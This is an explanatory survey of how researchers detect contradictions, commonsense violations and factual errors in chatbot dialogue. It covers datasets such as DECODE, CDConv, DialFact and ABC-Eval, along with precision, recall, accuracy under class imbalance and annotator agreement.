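# Detecting Contradictions, Commonsense Violations and Factual Errors in Dialogue with Large Language Models

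## What counts as an error in a dialogue turn, and how detectors are scored

Error detection in dialogue means deciding whether a turn in a conversation contains a given kind of mistake. The turn might contradict something the same speaker said earlier, misstate what the other speaker said, conflict with common sense, or state something false about the world. People can do this themselves, and researchers have trained specialised classifiers for parts of the task. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs) for it.

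A detector takes a target turn (the single utterance to judge), the dialogue context (the earlier turns supplied with it) and the type of error to check for, and it outputs yes or no. In *CDConv*, a benchmark of Chinese conversations, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) write a conversation between a user and a chatbot as u₁, b₁, …, uₙ, bₙ and ask whether the last chatbot turn, bₙ, makes a contradiction. In that notation, a detector is a function f(C, bₙ, e), where C is some or all of the conversation before bₙ and e is the error type.

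### An example with four errors

In an invented eight-turn conversation, Dana writes the odd turns and a chatbot writes the even ones. Dana opens with "I'm taking my sister to Lisbon on Friday. Neither of us drinks coffee, so we need a good tea room." The chatbot replies in turn 2, "Lovely! I've never been to Portugal, but I'd like to go." In turn 3, Dana mentions wanting to see the big red bridge over the river, and the chatbot answers in turn 4, "That's the 25 de Abril Bridge, which opened in 1986." Dana then worries about a forecast of heavy rain all Saturday, and the chatbot says in turn 6, "Then leave your umbrellas at the hotel, so you stay dry on your walk." When Dana asks for one last tip, the chatbot replies in turn 8, "Start with the strong coffee you two love. I had one every morning when I lived in Lisbon."

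Turn 4 contains a factual error. The bridge opened in 1966, but nothing in the conversation shows this and few people know it offhand, so a detector needs an outside source or must have learned the date in training. Turn 6 is a commonsense violation, which a detector can catch only with everyday knowledge about umbrellas that nearly everyone has without looking it up.

Turn 8 has two errors, and both depend on the history. The coffee "you two love" is a partner contradiction because it conflicts with what Dana said in turn 1. The claim to have lived in Lisbon is a self-contradiction because it conflicts with what the same speaker said about Portugal in turn 2. A detector that saw only the previous four turns could not catch either error. To catch the second, it would need to know that Lisbon is in Portugal as well as have the full history.

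Detecting a speaker's self-contradictions can require reading the other speakers' turns too. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a chatbot answers one question with "Dogs, cats" and a later one by saying that it dislikes cats. The answers contradict each other only if the user's first question was which animals the chatbot likes. Zheng and colleagues call conflicts inside a conversation intrinsic and conflicts with outside information, such as facts or a written profile, extrinsic.

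### Where the definitions draw the line

The names of these four errors come largely from ABC-Eval, a scheme for human annotators that Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, built from yes/no labels on every chatbot turn. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, rewrote the definitions as instructions for a language model. Their version settles a number of borderline cases:

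| Error | Also counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Two incompatible statements within one turn; a claim that is extremely implausible given what the speaker has already shared | A false statement about the world, on its own; a conflict with what the other speaker said |
| Partner contradiction | An assumption about the partner that nobody could make from the conversation; a question the partner has already answered | A difference of opinion, or of circumstances, between the two speakers |
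| Commonsense violation | An unfounded assumption; a highly illogical statement; a question with an obvious answer | A turn that is merely off topic, or too vague to mean anything |
| Incorrect fact | An unproven, highly controversial or clearly misleading claim; a public place or organisation that does not exist | Preferences, estimates, predictions and private details of the speakers' lives |

The error categories overlap. The 2023 instructions for commonsense violations also mention turns that are "highly illogical or self-contradictory", so an annotator could reasonably give turn 8 that label too. This is one reason to ask the detector about each error separately instead of making it choose a single label.

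The four error types also differ in how annotators could settle a disagreement. In the bridge example, they can look up the date. For common sense errors, the instructions require annotators to judge whether a vast majority of people would agree that the response makes no sense, and two careful annotators can reach different answers. Other lists of error types use different categories.

### Who wants a detector, and for what

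One use of error detection is testing chatbots. For *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) generated tens of thousands of conversations in six languages between simulated users and eight chatbots. They had GPT-4.1 label the problems because paying people to read that many conversations would have cost too much.

Researchers also use detectors to clean training data. In *CharDuplex*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a voice assistant to stay in character, using synthetic conversations. One language model wrote the dialogues, and a second checked them for logical consistency and for agreement with the character description and earlier turns. Dialogues with local defects were repaired and checked again, while those with broader failures were regenerated.

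Detectors can also work while people are still talking. *Jarvis*, the system of Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026), joins a video meeting as an extra participant with a copy of a document that the group shared beforehand. It compares each turn with the document. If someone misstates a fact and nobody corrects it within a few turns, it speaks up and cites the passage. Jarvis counts a statement as incorrect only if the document contradicts it, so a false claim about some other document may fall outside the check.

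All three rely on an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to evaluate text. Finch and colleagues' 2023 prompt shows the basic form. It contains the dialogue context, a question about one error, the target turn, the definition of that error, and a request for some reasoning followed by a yes or no that a program can read. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such judges as a cheap and scalable alternative to human evaluation. However, a judge's mistakes scale too. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, point out that developers now use judges to score training data and decide on releases, so a weak judge may reward the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing.

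### Two neighbouring tasks

Detecting errors and avoiding them are different skills, and a model that does well at one may not do well at the other. Researchers test avoidance by counting the errors in turns the model writes, and detection by checking its verdicts on turns from any source. Detection is often easier, and Tang and colleagues rely on this when they use a model to verify synthetic conversations. But their verifier receives the location and type of the intended flaw, which makes its job easier than a detector's. Detection can also be no easier than avoidance when the error is factual, because a model with the wrong opening date for a bridge is likely both to write that date and to approve it in someone else's turn.

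Evaluations also differ in whether they judge each turn or the whole dialogue. ABC-Eval labels each turn, whereas many evaluations score the whole conversation from 1 to 5, and *MEDAL* checks whether a problem occurs anywhere in it. The percentage of turns with errors is not comparable to the percentage of dialogues with errors. If 6% of a chatbot's turns contain an error, independently of one another, the chance of at least one error in a conversation with 15 chatbot turns is 1 − 0.94¹⁵, or about 60%.

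A judge can also reach the right verdict on a whole dialogue for the wrong reason. To rule that out, Tang and colleagues show the judge two conversations, one with a single planted flaw. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, locates the flawed turn in the other and names the type of flaw.

### Scoring a detector

Scoring compares a detector's output with human labels. By convention, the "positive" class is the one the detector is meant to find, which here is turns that contain the error. The comparison gives four counts: erroneous turns the detector flags (true positives, TP), error-free turns it flags (false positives, FP), erroneous turns it misses (false negatives, FN) and error-free turns it doesn't flag (true negatives, TN). Five common measures use these counts.

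| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged turns that really contain the error |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of real errors that the detector flags |
| Positive-class F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of error-free turns that the detector leaves unflagged |
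| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | Share of all turns that the detector gets right |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 turns, 60 contain an error, so the base rate, the share of turns with an error, is 6%. One detector never flags anything, a second flags every turn, and a third flags 90 turns, 45 of which contain an error.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Positive-class F1 | Specificity | Accuracy |
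|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | undefined | 0% | 0 | 100% | 94% |
| Always flags | 6% | 100% | 0.11 | 0% | 6% |
| Flags 90 turns | 50% | 75% | 0.60 | 95% | 94% |

The detector that never flags anything is useless, yet it is 94% accurate. The third detector finds three quarters of the errors but has the same accuracy, because its 45 false alarms offset its 45 correct flags.

The reason is that accuracy equals base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × specificity. With a base rate of 6%, recall contributes at most 6 percentage points. On a test set where half the turns contain errors, the silent detector would drop to 50%, and the third one, with the same recall and specificity as before, would score 85%. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate, which also affects precision. Google's machine learning course advises against using accuracy on heavily imbalanced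 data, and dialogue data is usually heavily imbalanced. Zheng and colleagues call the two classes "extremely unbalanced" in natural conversations with chatbots.

F1 can also mislead, because it can be computed for the error-free turns, where the silent detector scores 0.97. An F1 score reported without naming the class could be for either class, or an average of the two.

Which measure matters most depends on the use. An agent that interrupts a meeting needs high precision, since every false alarm distracts everyone there. A filter for synthetic training data can discard some good dialogues without much harm, so recall probably matters more.

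Someone testing a chatbot may care less about individual turns than about its overall error rate, and simply counting flags gives the wrong answer. The third detector flags 9% of turns when the true rate is 6%. Lee and colleagues use a classical correction for this. With the error as the positive class, it reads:

true error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.09 + 0.952 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.952 − 1), or about 0.06, which matches the true rate. Without the correction, this detector overstates the error rate of any chatbot whose true rate is below about 16% and understates it above that, so it makes a good and a bad chatbot look more alike than they are. The correction requires estimates of the detector's recall and specificity from a sample with human labels. Lee and colleagues treat *correct* responses as positive, so what they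 call sensitivity (another name for recall) is specificity here.

### How far the human labels can be trusted

Raw agreement between annotators has the same problem as accuracy. Artstein's chapter on annotator agreement describes a search for a rare phenomenon that covered about 200 of the more than 19,000 words and symbols in a text. Two annotators who marked completely different sets of 200 would still agree on 98% of the text.

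Chance-corrected measures deal with this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Krippendorff's alpha is similarly 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it also works with more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scales (*Rating Roulette*, 2025).

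If two annotators each flag 60 of the 1,000 turns and have 40 in common, they agree on 96% of turns. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.06² + 0.94², or 88.7%, so kappa is 0.65. If they shared only 20 turns, raw agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would fall to 0.29. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. That rule needs some care for rare errors because, as *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) notes, kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high.

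How well human annotators agree also sets a realistic target for a detector. In 2023, Finch and colleagues measured human performance by treating one annotator's labels as the truth and scoring the other annotator against them, just as they scored the models. By this method, the two annotators with 40 turns in common get a positive-class F1 of 0.67. The third detector's 0.60 is only 0.07 below that figure, compared with 0.40 below a perfect score.

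## Trained classifiers and the first dialogue datasets, 2019 to 2022

Before general-purpose language models could judge dialogue from written instructions, researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of error, using thousands of labelled examples. For contradictions, they started from an existing task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier labels the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. If the premise is "I have a pet dog", then "I own an animal" is an entailment, "I have no pets" is a contradiction and "I work in a bank" is neutral.

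Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, released 570,000 such pairs, about a hundred times more than any earlier collection. Crowd workers read a picture's caption and wrote a hypothesis for each label (*Lost in Inference*, 2024). But conversation differs from captions, and classifiers trained on these pairs did badly on dialogue.

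### Persona consistency as a sentence-pair task

Some chatbots of the late 2010s were given a persona, a few sentences describing the character they were meant to play, and often contradicted it. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) treated finding these contradictions as an NLI task by assuming that each one lies in a pair of sentences, either two turns by the same speaker or a turn and a persona sentence. They left out conflicts that take three or more sentences to express. They also defined contradiction more loosely than a logician would, counting "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" because the same person is unlikely to say both.

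Most of the labels came from rules. Workers reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences to a triple such as (I, have_pet, dog), and a program attached the triples to matching turns in Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters. A pair of sentences with the same triple counted as an entailment. Changing "like" to "dislike", "short" to "tall" or three sisters to four produced a contradiction. This gave 310,110 training pairs, but the labels were noisy. When three people checked each of the 16,500 test pairs, a majority agreed with the automatic label for only 75% of them.

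On those agreed pairs, the best classifier chose the right label 92% of the time. Another, InferSent, scored 90% after training on Dialogue NLI but only 47% after training on the caption pairs. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 35%. Welleck's team then used the best classifier to rank contradictory replies lower among a chatbot's candidates. In a test about possessions and family, where about a third of the candidates contradicted the persona, the share of top-ranked replies that did so fell from 32.5% to 9.0%.

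### DECODE and turn-by-turn comparison

Dialogue NLI covered only personal facts. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a dataset of contradictions in general conversation. Crowd workers received part of an existing conversation between two people and added one or two turns, so that the last turn contradicted something the same speaker had said. They also marked the earlier turns involved. No worker could write more than 20 examples, which kept the set varied. DECODE contains 17,713 contradictory dialogues and an equal number of ordinary conversations from the same sources, which serve as the error-free examples. For each contradictory dialogue in the validation and test sets, three more people had to agree unanimously that it contained a contradiction.

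A second test set contained 764 dialogues between people and bots. The people were sometimes told to try to make the bot contradict itself, and half of the dialogues ended with it doing so.

Nie and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier. The first reads the whole dialogue context as one text, together with the target turn. The second pairs the target turn with each earlier turn by the same speaker, estimates the probability of a contradiction for each pair, and keeps the highest:

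p(contradiction) = max f(uᵢ, uₙ), over all earlier turns uᵢ by the speaker of uₙ

If the result is above 0.5, the classifier flags the turn. In the Lisbon conversation, it would compare turn 8 with turns 2, 4 and 6, so it could detect the contradiction in the claim to have lived in Lisbon and identify turn 2 as the evidence. But it doesn't use Dana's turns, so it would miss the partner contradiction about coffee.

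The table gives accuracy for versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers trained further for such tasks. Half the dialogues in each test set contained a contradiction.

| Method | Training data | Human-written contradictions | Human-bot dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dialogue | DECODE | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Turn by turn | DECODE | 93.2% | 84.7% |
| Turn by turn | Dialogue NLI | 76.5% | 75.3% |
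| Turn by turn | General NLI data | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The whole-dialogue classifier outperformed the turn-by-turn version on the kind of data it had trained on but did much worse on real chatbot turns. This may be because it had partly learned to recognize the style of deliberately written contradictions. In another test, Nie and colleagues deleted the earlier turns that the last turn contradicted, which left no contradiction to find. The whole-dialogue classifier still reported a contradiction in about 66% of cases, compared with 22% for the turn-by-turn version.

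Even the better classifier, which worked turn by turn, raised mostly false alarms when contradictions occurred at their natural rate. Of 8,933 turns from the conversations with bots, 381 (4.3%) were contradictions. The classifier caught 74% of these (recall), but only 24% of the turns it flagged were contradictions (precision), for an F1 of 0.36. This amounts to about 280 correct flags and 900 false alarms.

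The classifier was more useful for comparing chatbots, since its average score for each bot correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found. But a detector that helps choose replies is a poor measure of how much they improve. When the classifier chose among 40 candidate replies from the chatbot BlenderBot, the share of replies it flagged fell from 29% to 1%, while the share that human judges flagged fell only from 32% to 26%.

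### CDConv: provoking chatbots into contradictions

People wrote DECODE's training examples. For CDConv, Zheng and colleagues wanted contradictions from chatbots, but these are rare in ordinary use. They found only about one per 30 turns in 200 conversations with the Chinese chatbots EVA and PLATO, so they provoked chatbots into producing contradictions.

Each conversation has four turns. A person asks the chatbot a question, the chatbot answers, a program constructs a follow-up, and the chatbot answers again. This second answer is the target turn. The follow-ups imitate user behavior that tends to make chatbots contradict themselves. Some are short, empty replies such as "Emm", some ask about something already mentioned, and others repeat the first question in different words or with a word changed to its opposite. The most effective follow-up asked whether the chatbot knew something that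 the user had just said. EVA's answer contradicted the conversation 62% of the time and PLATO's 43%.

Two annotators labelled each conversation, and a third joined them if they disagreed. In 37% of the 11,660 conversations, the chatbot's last turn contradicted itself, the chatbot's role or the conversation history. A classifier that never reported a contradiction would therefore have been about 63% accurate. A RoBERTa classifier was 75.7% accurate when it read only the chatbot's two turns and 78.6% accurate when it read all four turns. The best system, at 80.4%, used three classifiers in sequence, each checking the relevant part of the conversation for one kind of contradiction. Some of the remaining mistakes came from a lack of knowledge or arithmetic ability. In one missed contradiction, a chatbot said that it worked two or three hours a day and then gave its hours as 8.30 am to 6.30 pm.

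More context helped on CDConv, while on DECODE the classifier with more context did worse on real chatbots. The two findings are compatible. In CDConv, leaving out the user's questions loses information, as in the earlier example about cats. But CDConv's training and test conversations came from the same two chatbots and used the same kinds of follow-up, so any shortcut learned in training would still have worked in the test.

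Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them*, tested whether classifiers trained on one dataset work on another. They used CDConv and their own Chinese dataset, in which people wrote the contradictions. When trained on the human-written set, the whole-dialogue classifier had an F1 of 0.91 on that set and 0.23 on CDConv, while the sentence-pair classifier went from 0.73 to 0.49. When trained on CDConv and tested on the human-written set, the whole-dialogue classifier scored 0.15 and the sentence-pair classifier 0.35. The sentence-pair classifiers again transferred better, though neither type transferred well.

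### DialFact: checking claims against Wikipedia

Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DialFact*, divided the checking of facts in dialogue into three steps and tested each one:

1. Decide whether the turn contains a checkable claim.
2. Search Wikipedia for relevant pages and select the sentences that bear on the claim.
3. Decide whether this evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to settle it.

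In one example, someone mentions family in Ireland and asks whether the other speaker has been there. The reply "I haven't been but want to!" contains nothing to check. The evidence supports a reply that places Ireland in the north Atlantic and refutes one that places it in the north Pacific. A reply calling it the most popular tourist location in Europe can be checked, but the evidence neither supports nor refutes it.

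The dataset has 22,245 claims, all replies in conversations where one speaker could consult Wikipedia. Crowd workers wrote about half. Programs produced the rest, for example by negating a true statement, swapping a name or giving a language model the wrong evidence to write from. Gupta and colleagues kept the generated claims that confused existing classifiers most, and people then labelled them.

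The first step, deciding whether a claim can be checked, was harder than the best method's 82.8% accuracy suggests. Only about 12% of the test claims were uncheckable, so calling every claim checkable would have been about 88% accurate. The best method's F1 on the uncheckable claims was just 0.39. People also found the distinction hard, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49. For instance, "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time" could be an opinion or a factual claim.

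In the second step, a search based on the claim alone found a page with the right evidence 61% of the time. Adding the two previous turns raised this to 75%, probably because claims in conversation often don't name their subject. In the third step, the best classifier was 69.2% accurate with evidence chosen by annotators, but 51.6% accurate with retrieved evidence. The three labels were about equally common, so guessing would have scored about 33%. Even with the annotators' evidence, classifiers trained on Dialogue NLI and DECODE reached only 43% and 38%, so training on contradictions in conversation helped them little with checking facts.

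*BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) tested a newer trained classifier on DialFact, and retrieval was still the weak point. The classifier was 62.7% accurate with the annotators' evidence but 34.9% accurate, barely better than guessing, with the single best passage found by search. Replacing pronouns in a claim with the names they stood for improved the search, but a wrong name can change what the claim says, and overall accuracy fell to 34.1%. Using only the replacements that passed a consistency check raised it to 35.5%.

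### ACCENT: a score for common sense

Databases of everyday knowledge could serve as evidence for common sense, which had no equivalent of Wikipedia's sentences to quote. *ACCENT*, by Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues (2023), came slightly later than the other systems but has a similar design. It covers events and how they relate, such as what someone needs before doing something or how they feel afterwards.

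ACCENT scores a chatbot's reply for commonsense using two models. The first extracts triples from the reply and the turn before it. For example, if the reply implies that a person who likes to paint needs an oxygen mask, the model extracts (likes to paint, needs, to get an oxygen mask). The second model, trained on a database of everyday events, receives the first two parts of each triple and generates ten likely endings, such as "to get a paint brush". The triple's score is the similarity in meaning between its actual ending and the closest of the ten. ACCENT averages the scores of all the triples, and gives 0.5 if it finds none.

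On 100 test replies, the scores had a correlation of 0.30 with people's ratings, which is weak but higher than the alternatives, which reached at most 0.17. The correlation rose to 0.42 when people extracted the triples by hand, so automatic extraction was part of the problem.

ACCENT also produced a continuous score, which, as Finch and colleagues pointed out, needs a threshold or a further classifier to determine whether a turn contains an error. Choosing a threshold would have been difficult. When a user said that they hated vegetables and the chatbot congratulated them on eating so healthily, ACCENT gave the reply 0.45, while people's ratings were 0.53 on the same scale. Averaging can also hide an error. A reply with two sensible triples at 0.9 and an absurd one at 0.2 scores 0.67, well above a harmless reply with no events. A low score may also mean only that a remark is unusual, for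 example that someone who likes to paint needs a train ticket to Florence.

### Gaps in the training data and in coverage

Most of these systems learned from contradictions that people had written on purpose or from sentences that programs had altered, but chatbots make different mistakes. For *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 10,000 contradictory replies from eight chatbots and examined 50 from each. For seven of the eight, at least 8% of the examined replies also contradicted themselves within a single turn, while none of 200 contradictions sampled from DECODE did.

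The chatbots' contradictions were also less clear-cut. Where at least one of three annotators saw a contradiction, the other two agreed 78% of the time for DECODE but only 30% for the chatbot replies. In one example, a chatbot continues the dialogue as a speaker who has just had a promising interview. It says the interview went well because "they called me back to set up an interview", which is a contradiction only if both mentions refer to the same interview. A detector trained on human-written contradictions had limited accuracy on such replies.

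In 2023, Finch and colleagues looked for specialised classifiers for four types of error and found suitable ones for only two. They found none for partner contradictions and none that gave a yes-or-no label for commonsense violations. Some datasets came close to covering partner contradictions. In one CDConv conversation, the user says that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, and the chatbot, asked a moment later when they bloom, doesn't know. But Zheng and colleagues labelled such cases as history contradictions, the same category they used when the chatbot contradicted itself, so a classifier trained on CDConv could not distinguish the two.

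## Lists of error types, from dialogue breakdowns to changes of belief

CDConv puts self-contradictions and partner contradictions under one label, but other lists of error types separate them. Researchers have made such lists to find where conversations fail, to compare chatbots, to check claims against documents and to test long-term memory, so the same turn can count as an error on one list but not on another.

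### Breakdowns and their causes

The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, a competition that Higashinaka and colleagues described in 2016, dealt with the effects of errors rather than their types. Annotators judged how easily the conversation could continue after each system turn. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) defines the three labels as "not a breakdown" when the conversation is easy to continue, "possible breakdown" when it is difficult to continue smoothly, and "breakdown" when it is difficult to continue at all. People judge this differently, and in the fifth edition 15 to 30 annotators labelled each turn.

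*Detect, Explain, Escalate* (Ghassel, Li and Zhu, 2025) gives an example in which a system says it's nice to go shopping alone and, two turns later, that it's fun to go with somebody. The system contradicts itself, but a breakdown label records only that the user would struggle to reply. The label can also miss errors. In the Lisbon conversation, Dana could easily carry on after hearing the wrong opening date for the bridge, so turn 4 would probably not be labelled a breakdown.

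In 2021, Higashinaka and colleagues published a taxonomy of dialogue errors that combined a list based on theory with one based on observed errors. It has 17 error types at four levels. An utterance can be faulty in itself, respond badly to the previous turn, fit poorly with the wider context, or breach social norms. Several later lists, including ABC-Eval, borrow from this taxonomy.

### ABC-Eval: one yes-or-no question per behaviour

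Finch and colleagues designed ABC-Eval to compare chatbots in more detail than ratings allow. *Enriching Open-Domain Dialogue Models with Predictive Social Commonsense* (Finch, 2024) illustrates the idea with a bot that is building a life-size model of a plane for its brother, who hates planes. A rater might give this bot 2 out of 5 for common sense, but labelling every turn would also show which turns are odd and how often they occur.

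The design went through three pilots. In the first, annotators applied 17 labels at once. They agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18, and complained that they couldn't keep track of so many labels. For the second pilot, the developers split the labels among six smaller tasks, and alpha rose to 0.49. Part of the gain came from using more graduate students, but alpha also rose among graduate students alone, from 0.39 to 0.50. This is some evidence for asking annotators about one kind of error at a time, although the pilots covered only a few conversations each.

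The version used in the main study has 16 labels in eight tasks. Some describe good or neutral behaviour, such as using a fact correctly or changing the topic. The table shows the four labels that correspond to the errors in the Lisbon conversation. The figures cover 1,634 chatbot turns that two people labelled independently. Each share is the average of the two people's results, and the alphas are calculated from the agreement and label counts that Finch and colleagues published in 2023.

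| Label | Definition | Share of turns | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact contradiction | Invents or misstates encyclopedic or expert knowledge | 7% | 0.65 |
| Commonsense contradiction | Misunderstands or contradicts common knowledge | 20% | 0.44 |
| Partner contradiction | Contradicts or misremembers something the user said earlier | 9% | 0.43 |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts something the chatbot said earlier | 6% | 0.41 |

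Agreement is by far the highest on the label for facts, probably because annotators can look up the answer. The low agreement on self-contradiction is more surprising, since both statements are in the conversation, but annotators have to notice the earlier one and decide whether both can be true.

Agreement was this low even though the annotators had been trained. For each task, they labelled three specially written conversations, and after each one the software showed them their mistakes with explanations. The third conversation was also a test, and for the tasks covering these four errors, anyone who got three or more turns wrong could not continue. Finch and colleagues had also tried students and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a general crowdsourcing site, but too few students took part and too few of the workers passed. The final annotators came from a company specialising in language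 annotation. They earned about $20 an hour, twice the rate for the other groups, so pay may explain some of the difference.

They labelled 400 conversations between students and four chatbots: BlenderBot 2, a version of BlenderBot that used the DECODE classifier to choose its replies, the largely rule-based Emora, and BART-FiD-RAG, which retrieved text to base its answers on. Commonsense errors were the most common of the four error types, appearing in about 15–20% of chatbot turns, or two or three times in a conversation with about 15 such turns. Self-contradictions and partner contradictions each appeared in roughly 5% of turns, somewhat less than in the sample with two annotators. BlenderBot 2 got facts wrong in less than 1% of its turns, so the other three chatbots must have made nearly all the factual errors.

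Finch and colleagues then tested how well each label predicted the students' ratings of their conversations. Commonsense errors were among the strongest predictors, and both kinds of contradiction also helped predict the ratings. Factual errors predicted them poorly, perhaps because students often didn't notice them. A list of errors chosen because they predict user satisfaction could therefore leave out factual errors, a serious omission for a chatbot that people rely on for information.

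Some labels also distinguished between the four chatbots better than others. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the rate of factual errors differed significantly in all six pairs of chatbots, the rate of self-contradictions in five, the rate of commonsense errors in two, and the rate of partner contradictions in one. Finch and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have had similar rates of partner contradiction by coincidence.

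### Contradictions regrouped

For CDConv, Zheng and colleagues derived their categories from the contradictions they found in 200 conversations with Chinese chatbots. They divided them by what the chatbot's last turn conflicts with:

- **Intra-sentence contradiction** (16% of cases): two parts of the turn conflict. Asked whether it has children, a chatbot answers, "No, I only have a daughter."
- **Role confusion** (18%): the chatbot speaks as if it were the user. After saying that it is in the third year of junior high school and asking "and you?", it answers its own question by claiming to be older and in senior high.
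- **History contradiction** (54%): the turn conflicts with something earlier in the conversation, whoever said it.

The remaining cases, under 12%, mostly conflicted with facts or with the time of the chat, and Zheng and colleagues left them out. Annotators checked the three types in the order above and stopped at the first that applied, so a turn that contradicted both itself and the history counted only as an intra-sentence contradiction. ABC-Eval has no label for role confusion, and the school example would be a self-contradiction under its definitions.

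Newer chatbots made different mistakes, which led to new lists. For *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) read 100 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written and found almost no replies that were ungrammatical or off topic. Most of the problems were contradictions and lapses of common sense. They then had GPT-4 label more than 120,000 turns using a new list, in which a turn is labelled "coherence" if it contradicts or ignores earlier information. This label covers seven of Higashinaka's 17 types and does not separate self-contradictions from partner contradictions, although the two were equally common in the 100 dialogues.

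The list grew during labelling because GPT-4 kept reporting problems that weren't on it. One was the "assumption", where a speaker takes for granted something nobody has said, such as a romantic relationship. Another was a mismatch between names and pronouns, which arose because the dialogues' creators had swapped many names at random without changing the pronouns. Mendonça and colleagues gave both problems their own labels, which let users of the data filter them out. The final list has no label for factual errors.

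People who checked a sample of GPT-4's labels accepted 86% of them on average, but agreement between the checkers was only fair to moderate, with a mean kappa of 0.36. One published example shows why people might disagree. A woman doubts she can find a job that pays as much as her current one, then says her current job doesn't pay well. GPT-4 called this a contradiction, but both statements could easily be true.

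For *MEDAL*, Mendonça and colleagues adapted eight labels from ABC-Eval: uninterpretable, unsafe, lacks empathy, lacks common sense, repetitive, incoherent, irrelevant and non-factual. This list again has a label for false facts but still has no separate one for contradictions. "Incoherent" applies when a chatbot contradicts itself or makes statements that don't follow logically from what came before. A partner contradiction has to fit under the second part of this definition, along with replies that lose track of the conversation. MEDAL labels whole dialogues, so a dialogue with five false statements gets the same single "non-factual" label as a dialogue with one.

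### Smaller units: claims and changes of belief

One turn can contain a true statement, a false one and an opinion. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides each chatbot turn into atomic claims, minimal statements that can each be checked alone, including those the speaker only implies. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields one claim about embroidery and another about what the speaker knew.

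VISTA is for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. A language model compares each claim with a reference text, the document supplied as evidence, and with a store of claims from the chatbot's earlier turns. If these sources directly support the claim, it is "verified". Otherwise, the model gives one of four reasons:

- **Contradicted**: the sources refute it. One example is a claim that a science park is indoors when the document describes it as outdoors.
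- **Lacking evidence**: it may be factual, but the sources don't settle it.
- **Out of scope**: it is an opinion or a personal experience, such as the speaker's favourite painter.
- **Abstention**: the speaker declines to answer or says that they don't know.

Verified and out-of-scope claims go into the store. The chatbot's opinions and experiences belong there because it may contradict them later.

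The label "lacking evidence" describes the evidence supplied, not whether the claim is true. Lewis and colleagues give the example of the claim that the Cleveland Guardians are the only baseball team in Ohio, checked against a text that doesn't mention any others. The claim is false, since Cincinnati has the Reds, but the label is correct.

Three linguistics students applied these labels to 888 claims and reached an alpha of 0.83, far higher than for any of the four ABC-Eval labels above. Smaller units and a supplied document probably both made the task easier. Almost half of the claims were verified, about a quarter were out of scope, and about a quarter lacked evidence. Only eight were contradicted, so the alpha is weak evidence of how well people agree on contradictions.

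All of these lists treat a conflict between two statements as a mistake, but people also change their minds and their plans. Panda (2026), in *TWIST*, proposes a test for systems that remember long conversations and warn when something no longer fits. It distinguishes five types of "belief transition", the relation between an earlier and a later statement:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
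| Contradiction | The statements are incompatible and nothing in the record reconciles them | "I'd never move back to Europe", then a mention of applying for jobs in Stockholm |
| Supersession | The later statement replaces the earlier one, and the record shows their order | A flight on Friday, later moved to Saturday |
| Acknowledged revision | The speaker openly marks the change | "I know I said never, but…" |
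| Coexistence | Both statements are true, at different times or in different respects | Painting and pottery as hobbies |
| Uncertain update | There are hints of a change, but nobody states one | "I miss Sweden sometimes, especially in winter" |

Only the first type calls for a warning about a conflict. Panda uses acknowledged revisions and uncertain updates as hard negatives (error-free examples built to look like errors), so that a system can't score well by flagging every mention of Sweden. When asked what the speaker believes now after an acknowledged revision, the system also has to give the later statement and keep the earlier one as history.

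The line between contradiction and supersession is less clear than it appears in the table. Thirteen sessions separate the remark about Europe from the job applications, so their order is clear from the record, and the speaker may have changed her mind. But she never says so, which seems to be what matters. The distinction would matter less for the chatbot in Lisbon, because someone who has never been to Portugal can't later turn out to have already lived there.

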